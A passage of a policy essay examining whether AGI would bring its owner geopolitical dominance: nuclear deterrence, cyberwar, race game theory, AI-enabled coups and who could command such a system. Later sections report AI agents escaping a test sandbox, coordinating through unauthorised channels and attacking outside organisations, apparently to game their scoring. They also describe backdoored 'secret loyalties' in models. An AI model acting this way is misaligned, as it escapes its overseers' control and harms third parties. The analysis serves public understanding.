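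Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel as evidence that missile defence can work. Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of some 300 missiles. At that rate, three missiles would still get through, and they could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for each missile. Fearon replies that a country facing such a shield could smuggle bombs in or send them underwater. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

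Fearon's argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons and, to some extent, their allies. He accepts that the first state to use AGI well might take territory from a non-nuclear country, or disputed territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He also thinks a state that could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own could have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a time. So AGI could let a state dominate its region even if it could not dominate the world.

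Nuclear weapons also do little to preserve a country's influence. North Korea is hard to invade, but it has almost no say in how the rest of the world trades or governs itself. A country that fell far behind in AI could keep its independence and still have to accept other people's technology, standards and prices.

### If superintelligence is different in kind

These countermeasures all defend against weapons that people can already imagine. A general in 1900 could have prepared for better artillery but not for nuclear weapons, because nobody yet knew the physics. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce such surprises, perhaps including a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely.

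Fearon objects that if AGI can do anything we imagine, there is no way to plan for it. There would also be little reason to race, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, or know which of two routes a general had picked by a private coin toss before the order went out. Nor could it reliably predict the outcome of a one-off event with thousands of interacting parts, such as a nuclear first strike. Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AGI could control people's minds on a large scale, but he considers that fanciful.

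He makes a good case that an attacker could not be confident of success, though this is weaker than showing that the attack would fail. That doubt should deter a cautious government, but it might not deter one that trusted its AI's forecast or believed it was about to lose everything anyway. The defender may also run out of time, because new submarines take years to build and an attacker in the middle of an intelligence explosion might need only months. However, decoys, paper codes and isolated networks do not require AGI, so a worried nuclear power can start on them long before a rival has it.

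### Cyber power

Cyberattacks are the most direct way to turn better AI into power over other countries, because they need no new factories. Weisiger considers them the most plausible area for AGI to far outperform people, but he doubts that they could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and did not disable Ukrainian society, and he sees no reliable way for an AGI to reach systems that are isolated from outside networks. However, the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, so isolation does not always protect a system.

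The security flaws that Anthropic's withheld Mythos model found suggest that AI can already find weaknesses an attacker could use. But disabling a prepared military for long enough to win a war would take far more than finding flaws.

Fearon points out that a defender with equally good AI could use it to find and close the same gaps, so the overall effect is unclear. If both sides had such AI, neither could be sure its own systems were secure. He thinks this could make both a little more reluctant to start a complex operation. Aschenbrenner's hacking shortcut therefore works only if the attacker has much better AI than the defender and can reach the defender's most important systems.

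### Power through adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power by spreading slowly through many industries. In his account, the country that adopts them most widely gains the most, even if another country invented them first. The United States overtook Britain this way before the First World War. Germany was ahead in the science-based chemical industry, but America trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and standardised production throughout its economy.

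Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied similar reasoning to war. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe think AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones.

If Ding is right, the United States could build AGI first and China could still gain more from it. Chinese policy seems to fit this strategy. Chan told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. But CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), an August study by Jacob Stokes, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though it is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley.

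In his CNAS study, Stokes also assumes for the sake of argument that one of the two countries builds AGI, and concludes that AGI would not "automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes identifies five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. Loss of control and political upheaval could weaken the country that built AGI. He calls his analysis informed speculation, so it is more useful as a list of possibilities than as evidence for any of them.

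Ding's theory applies best if AGI resembles electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because people had to redesign buildings and learn new skills. An AGI that did much of this work itself would shorten the delay, but an army would still have to build new equipment and persuade its officers to change how they fight.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had by far the world's largest economy. This is probably the closest history has come to the situation Aschenbrenner describes, and it did not lead to American control of the world.

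The monopoly did bring benefits. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war contributed. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, if Stalin was ever considering one. It also helped the United States reduce its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years.

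The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not make the Soviet Union accept American terms. In 1946 Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Communist governments took full power in Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June, the United States sent bombers to Britain, but it relied on an airlift to supply the city for almost a year. Communists won the civil war in China, and Soviet scientists kept working on their own bomb.

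One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, too few to guarantee that it could stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The bomb was also too destructive to use in most disputes. Weisiger thinks that even today a reliable nuclear monopoly would be of uncertain use in everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons.

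AGI could be more useful than the atomic bomb in several ways. A state could use it for small, deniable cyberattacks as well as for war, and to strengthen its defences and economy. AGI could also help build a better AGI, whereas owning an atomic bomb did nothing to speed up the design of the next one. AGI might also help its owner find and sabotage rival projects.

In other ways the AGI owner would be worse off than the United States was when only it had the atomic bomb. The bomb was a finished weapon whose effects everyone had seen, while AGI would first have to produce weapons. The American monopoly lasted four years, twelve times as long as the four months by which open-weight models lag the leading ones. And the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while America's main rivals now have many.

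American restraint was also partly a choice. Some people in the West, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, and a more ruthless government might have tried. The United States may also have felt little urgency, because in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government that expected its lead in AGI to last only a few months would be under more pressure to use it. The American monopoly therefore shows that a decisive weapon does not produce dominance by itself, but it does not show that an owner determined to dominate would fail.

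Aschenbrenner draws a hopeful lesson from the same period. He wants a coalition of democracies to win the race and then offer its rivals a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on dangerous uses, as he says America did with nuclear technology. The dates do not fit well, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, nineteen years after the American nuclear monopoly ended. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, and by then the two rivals could destroy each other.

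### What rivals would do to stop it

Even if AGI could never bring dominance, governments might act on the belief that it will. A state that expects a rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack before that happens. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists options ranging from cyberattacks and sabotage to assassinations and missile strikes on data centres.

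In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this incentive, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if every major power can sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, nobody will expect such an attempt to succeed.

Nuclear deterrence had clearer signals. A missile launch is hard to miss, but a government might not notice that a rival's AI project is approaching a dangerous level, or might attack a project that is not close to one. The target may not know who sabotaged it, which Mueller points out weakens any threat to punish the attacker. He adds that protecting everything is expensive because an AI industry has so many weak points. He also suggests that China might not attack at all, because it might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and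 then copy it, or might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private lab.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States should not race to build superintelligence, because racing could provoke an attack. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk a limited war to stop it. The United States could avoid that danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, which contradicts the case for racing; if it could keep a gigantic project secret, which is unlikely; or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves, which means that the United States might lose.

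This argument fits well with Fearon's. Racing for military dominance would gain a state much less if superintelligence cannot defeat nuclear deterrence, and would invite an attack if it can. The race therefore makes military sense only if superintelligence can defeat deterrence and rivals fail to notice or cannot act in time. That could happen in a very fast intelligence explosion, but a national strategy that relies on this would work only in a narrow set of circumstances.

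Unjustified fear could still cause a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. In a crisis, a state that feared losing its nuclear weapons might use them too early. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to "ride out" a rival's progress instead of trying to win outright. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-based weapons.

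American analysts already take these possibilities seriously. The CNAS study advises the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the US could still catch up.

### Whether racing is rational

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. They then argue that racing raises the risk of nuclear war, loss of control and other catastrophes, so they reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.

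That change alone does not refute the case for racing, because 1 is still better than 0. Their argument also works only if one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. With their revised numbers, holding back is better if racing would increase the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 40 to 80 percent. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, so the exact threshold means little. But it shows that the two sides need to settle how far China's decisions depend on America's.

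Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather both held back than win the race itself, and would race only if it expected the other to. An agreement to hold back would then be stable if each could check on the other. They expect such checks to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND collection, disagree because military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. Aschenbrenner adds that if a lead of a few months could be decisive, the temptation to cheat would be too strong for any treaty to hold.

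Two papers from May 2026 model the choice in more detail and reach nearly opposite conclusions. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the second-placed state gets almost nothing. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both sides suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. If the follower's share of the prize is zero, the payoffs are:

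- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a state compares leading with following. The state deploys once *V* is greater than *I*/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, the chance of safety is 80 percent, and a catastrophe would cost each side $20 trillion. For a prize worth $5 trillion, the leader can expect to lose $1 trillion and the follower $4 trillion. Both would rather lead, even though leading is a losing bet. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this is true the "suicide region":

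| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | A state deploys if the prize exceeds | Deployment has a positive expected value if the prize exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $6.25 trillion |
| $200 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $51.25 trillion |

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has a stronger reason to go first. In the $20 trillion case, if it thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the rival's only 75 percent, it will deploy however small the prize. Sharing the prize weakens the reason to go first, and Tan's formulas imply that the suicide region disappears in this example if the follower gets at least 44 percent of the prize.

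Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, let the winner's advantage *W* vary from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. Each state chooses to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which carries none. A catastrophe costs both sides *C*, measured against the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states, and fairly little uncertainty about who would win, their formulas give these thresholds:

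| Winner's advantage *W* | Both race if *C* is below | Each pauses only if it expects the other to, if *C* is between | Both pause regardless if *C* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the loser gets nothing) | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | never | 0 and 2.0 | 2.0 |

States can show restraint more easily if winning the race to AGI would bring a smaller advantage, so Fearon's and Ding's doubts about dominance are also reasons to expect less racing. More uncertainty about who would win also makes restraint easier. If one state is ahead, it may pause while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

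Whether restraint reduces the danger explains the models' disagreement better than the size of the prize does. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can reduce the risk by pausing, because a careful winner causes no catastrophe. Both states pause in that model if the catastrophe would be bad enough, even when *W* is 1 and the loser gets nothing, as in Tan's example.

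Both assumptions are extreme. Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race in which neither side can stop the other. Roussel and colleagues' "pause" is closer to perfectly safe development than to a moratorium, because one of the two states still wins. Real precautions would leave some risk, so restraint would be less attractive than it is in their table.

Roussel and colleagues' model probably fits 2026 better, because governments still have time to change each other's plans before the last stage of a race. They argue that fear of losing control has been growing, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump still declaring in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they see no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. In May, according to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders had told their representatives to set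 up a channel for talks about AI.

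## Who would command an AGI: the company, its insiders, the state or the system itself

Premise 5 of the ownership claim, that the owner commands the system, depends on who can give the system orders and whether it follows them. A government that wins a race to AGI gains little if the company that built the system can refuse the government's orders, and neither gains much if the system doesn't follow orders from either of them.

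### Ownership and command

Command, unlike a shareholder's claim on profits, means being able to decide what the system does and to stop other people from deciding otherwise. Nobody has complete command of a frontier system today, but several groups have a partial hold on it:

| Group | What it can compel | What it can block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders | A change of directors, if their shares carry enough votes | Deals that need their consent |
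| Board | The chief executive's departure, a change of policy | A release or a merger |
| Executives | What staff train and what the model may do | Access for customers and most employees |
| Staff with access | Little openly, but they could secretly alter a model | Work that needs their skills, by resigning |
| Compute supplier | Payment under long contracts | New capacity and, in the extreme, the use of its machines |
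| Home government | Whatever the courts allow, such as priority for defence orders | Exports, and use by its own agencies and contractors |

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, although Microsoft held a slightly larger stake after the company restructured in October 2025. The American Bazaar puts Microsoft's stake at about 27 percent, the Foundation's at 26 percent, and that of employees and other investors at 47 percent. Later funding rounds will have changed these figures. Microsoft's stake was then worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested. The Foundation appoints the company's board, according to Fritz AI's *Who Owns ChatGPT and OpenAI?*. A Foundation safety committee can also halt the release of a model, under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general.

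Microsoft's influence comes from its contracts. The October deal gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI verified by an independent panel (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft could therefore use an AGI that it neither built nor controlled. In return, it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, which weakened its influence as a supplier. Microsoft was also able to delay OpenAI's restructuring. Their negotiations lasted nearly a year and were the main obstacle to it, according to a second Fortune article (2025).

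OpenAI describes the nonprofit as holding "the authority that guides our future". In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used that authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company could not work without its staff. If an AGI could do the employees' work, their threat to resign would no longer worry the chief executive very much.

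### How a small group could seize a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the same point about governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers to take the buildings and officials to run the country afterwards, and these people can refuse. If AI could replace them, a few people who controlled the AI could take power without their cooperation.

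A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later buys, and the model might pass that loyalty to successors it helps to train. Executives could keep the most capable model to themselves and use it for hacking, planning and weapons design while everyone else relied on older systems.

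In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson begins with how people stage coups without AI. History supports his claim that refusal to take part matters. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed in three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly avoided using force, and lawmakers voted within three hours to end it.

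Needing fewer people also makes a plot easier to hide. If each participant has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it, a plot with 100 participants has a 13 percent chance of staying secret, while one with five has a 90 percent chance.

Replacing soldiers is the weakest step in the argument for now. AI might soon be able to plan a coup or run a tax office, but occupying a capital takes armed people or robots, and somebody would probably notice factories producing a robot army. But the plotters might not need to replace every soldier. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. A small automated force could be enough if it took over the broadcasters and convinced the rest of the army that resistance was hopeless. If a few units resisted anyway, the plotters would have to defeat them in combat.

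Secret loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Auditors can sometimes find hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This result is encouraging if auditors are independent and have full access, but an insider who controls the audit could prevent both.

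Whether a company or its insiders could use exclusive access to an AGI to seize power depends on how long their lead is. In mid-2026 leads were weeks or a few months. With leads that short, governments and rival companies would have AI nearly as good to help them detect and resist a plot. A company also has no army, whereas a head of state already has one, along with legal authority and access to every ministry, and so needs much less from AI. That makes a sitting leader who demands obedient AI systems a more likely danger than an ambitious chief executive.

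### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone take power illegally, and auditors to check models for secret loyalties. They want companies to share their most powerful capabilities with several institutions, so that no small group has sole access. They also want governments to require military AI to obey the law rather than any one person.

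Developers would struggle to write a rule against an AGI helping with coups, because experts disagree about when even a soldier should refuse an order. The Lawfare article *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* argues that soldiers' duty to obey civilian authority is not absolute, and that neutrality sometimes requires them to disobey. Kori Schake and Jason Smith objected strongly. A rule could still cover clear cases, such as an order to arrest a parliament.

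The people in charge of the safeguards could also abuse them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* imagines leaders using the risk of a coup as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Leaders who believed in the risk might also speed up the race with China. The commenter does not endorse this scenario, but the possibility is a good reason to divide oversight among courts, legislatures and competing companies instead of giving it all to the executive.

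Some people think some concentration of power is necessary because, if AI makes weapons of mass destruction cheap, someone must be able to stop that AI from spreading to everyone. This is a reason for strong enforcement, which a state could provide while still answering to voters and courts, but it is not a reason to trust a small group that no longer answers to either.

Anyone plotting a coup with AI would also have to trust it. Replacing soldiers and officials with machines removes the people who could restrain the machines if they had aims of their own, so an attempted coup would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

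### Whether the state would take over first

A government could use its police, courts and army to take control of an AI company long before the company became a rival. The United States has seized whole industries before. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed in 1916, and the government ran them until 1920. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such a law, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. A president with the support of Congress could probably nationalise an AI company, but one acting alone might lose in court.

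Public debate over government control of AI grew in 2026. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership.

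Each side has identified a real danger. Nationalisation would reduce the risk of a company's executives misusing the system, but it would give control of it to a head of state, who is already better placed to misuse it.

Asked whether the government might buy stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump told *TIME*, "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is the Intel deal, in which the government bought about 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion and received no board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed offering the government 5 percent. That stake would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, but on the Intel deal's terms it would give the government no control of the company.

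### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best test so far of whether a state can command an AI company is the dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department said no supplier should decide how the military used technology it had bought.

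On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes that label as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. He had therefore treated the company as both essential to national security and a threat to it.

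The courts disagreed with each other. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". The military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government.

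In a separate case under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The decision lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. It does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

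After almost nine months, the government had driven Anthropic out of defence work but had not made it drop either restriction. The contract was worth at most about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, so the company could absorb the loss. The order to contractors could have cost it much more if the courts had let it stand in full. This dispute doesn't show what would happen if the government used the Defense Production Act, or if it believed that a company had AGI and that the country's survival was at stake. Judges often defer to the executive in such emergencies.

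The appeals court's reasoning also bears on the safeguards against coups. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse some orders, in case a government gives orders it should not. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but found that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a developer that adds such a safeguard without the government's agreement risks losing its military business.

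### Pressure without a law

In November 2026, the government got its way much faster with a more important supplier, Nvidia. The company's board had rejected an offer by its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, to return during a national security investigation, but it reinstated him days later, on 23 November. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a report that Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for reinstating him. Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (quoted in Action News Jax, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

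Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* summarises a Washington Post report that Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the act as leverage. They could not have used it to appoint a chief executive, but they could have used it to make Nvidia shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened.

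The board also had a commercial reason to agree, since Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31 percent that day. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Washington can force a company to act against its interests, but better evidence that a president can, without passing a law or buying a share, influence who runs the main supplier of AI chips. An AGI's owner will depend on such suppliers, so a government could put pressure on the owner through them.

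### Regulation in Europe and promises in Washington

The European Union has more formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw one from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $138 million.

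Withdrawal is a bigger threat than the fine, because a company would lose its customers in 27 countries. But the Commission cannot take command of a model in an American data centre. The Act also exempts AI used only for military purposes, and its rules for general-purpose models largely exclude models that a company uses only internally. An AGI that its owner used to do research or plan a seizure of power might therefore fall outside these rules.

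The American equivalent is a voluntary accord, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside audits. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, objects that the accord is not binding and that no American authority can license a frontier model or stop its deployment. The same article reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about 80 percent of its commitments for computing infrastructure. If that is right, the company must pay those bills whether or not it releases its next model, which makes a promise to be cautious harder to keep.

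The accord might still be useful, because an outside auditor could find something that a court, a journalist or Congress then acts on. But the accord gives nobody the right to overrule a company that decides to go ahead.

### Whether the system obeys anyone

Whoever wins these contests will command an AGI only if they can make it do as it is told. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a large group of AI agents while testing their hacking skills in what it believed was isolation from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

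METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

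These incidents are good evidence that developers could not reliably keep their agents within bounds, or even promptly notice when the agents went beyond them. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power, because the developers had asked the agents to hack, and METR's explanation is closer to cheating in an exam than to rebellion. But if an agent disabled a hospital's computers to get a better score, the harm to the hospital would be the same as if the agent had been seeking power.

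OpenAI was still having trouble controlling its models in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused most work in which its most capable models use tools. Eight days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

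Even rare failures would matter at the scale of an AGI's work. If a system exceeded its instructions once in 10,000 tasks and did a million tasks a day, it would take 100 unauthorised actions a day. An owner could still get rich from such a system if most of those actions were harmless, since many companies sell imperfect software. But an owner who wanted to overpower a government would have to rely on the system while opponents tried to deceive it, and one serious mistake could end the attempt.

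OpenAI still had basic command, since it could stop the agents, interrupt training and decide not to release a model. The 2026 incidents don't show whether it could do the same with an AGI. A more capable system might understand its owner's intentions better and so make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it might also be better at hiding what it had done. The July agents left investigators a long record of messages, and a system trying to avoid detection would have good reason not to leave one.

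Control problems also shorten the owner's lead over rivals. A two-week pause uses up about an eighth of a four-month lead, and shelving a model could use up much more, unless rivals have to stop for the same reason. A developer that refuses to pause keeps its lead but accepts the risk of building the next system with agents it cannot fully trust.

Better alignment would help the owner only up to a point, because a well-aligned system would not necessarily obey every order. A chief executive or president who wanted to dominate others would need an AGI that carried out illegal orders. If developers succeed in building systems that refuse illegal orders, premise 5 will not hold for those orders.

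## Which human limits AGI could exceed, and which limits would remain

A perfectly obedient AGI could still be unable to cure a disease. The benefit claim therefore also depends on the premises that AI exceeds human limits (premise 7) and that those limits are the main thing holding back human welfare (premise 8). By the end of 2026 there was strong evidence for premise 7 in at least one field, mathematics, but premise 8 is much harder to support.

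### What software can escape

People think slowly, get tired, forget things and take about twenty years to educate. Software avoids these limits but has others.

| Human limit | How software escapes it | What limits the software instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of thought | Chips work much faster than neurons | Waiting for people, machines and experiments |
| Working hours | It needs no sleep, holidays or retirement | Electricity, and other uses for the same chips |
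| Memory | It can store and search whole libraries | How much it can consider at once |
| Learning a skill | Anyone with the files can copy a trained model | The cost of training the first copy |
| Number of workers | The owner can start more copies | The supply of chips |
| Breadth of knowledge | One model can study every field | Skills that nobody has written down or recorded |

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects the computers that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a computer can run for 8,760. One million copies at ten times human speed could therefore do as many hours of work in a year as 44 million full-time employees, about five times the number of full-time researchers UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018.

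Counting hours of work overstates what the copies could achieve. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may all miss something that a few people with different training would notice. And if Vinge was right that speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't give it human insight, some problems need a better mind rather than more time.

Comparing AI with one unaided person also overstates AI's advantage. Hospitals already run through the night by working in shifts, and a university's staff together know far more than any one professor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human ability includes the tools people use, AI among them. They expected to find few real-world tasks in which human limits matter enough for AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess. But organisations have a serious weakness,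 which is that their members share knowledge slowly. When one surgeon learns a better technique, thousands of others have to learn it separately, whereas a developer can give every copy of a model an improvement at once.

### Limits that bind any mind

Amodei lists five things that would hold back even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics.

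Greater intelligence would not by itself make cells divide faster or shorten a study that has to follow patients for five years. Experiments often have to happen in sequence too, because researchers need the result of one to design the next. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. A superintelligence might help them build a larger accelerator sooner, but it could not deduce in advance what the accelerator would measure.

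In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would then add only about 20 days of useful forecast, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, since errors at small scales grow faster. More intelligence could improve the measurements and the model, but it could not stop the errors from growing exponentially.

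AGI could ease limits on energy and materials but not remove them. Better designs may need less copper or electricity, and better surveys may find more copper, but factories would still need copper and electricity.

Law and consent differ from the other limits because people choose them. Amodei's examples include clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. He thinks regulation and misplaced fear have reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators. Some rules waste time, but a patient's right to refuse an experimental treatment is part of what makes medicine beneficial. An AGI that got around such limits would produce results faster but wouldn't necessarily make people better off.

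Some problems persist even when people know how to solve them. A measles vaccine has existed since 1963, yet measles still kills roughly 100,000 people a year, mostly because they never received it. AGI could help with delivery, for instance by designing a vaccine that needs no refrigeration, but it would help less where war keeps nurses out of a district.

### Amodei's compressed century

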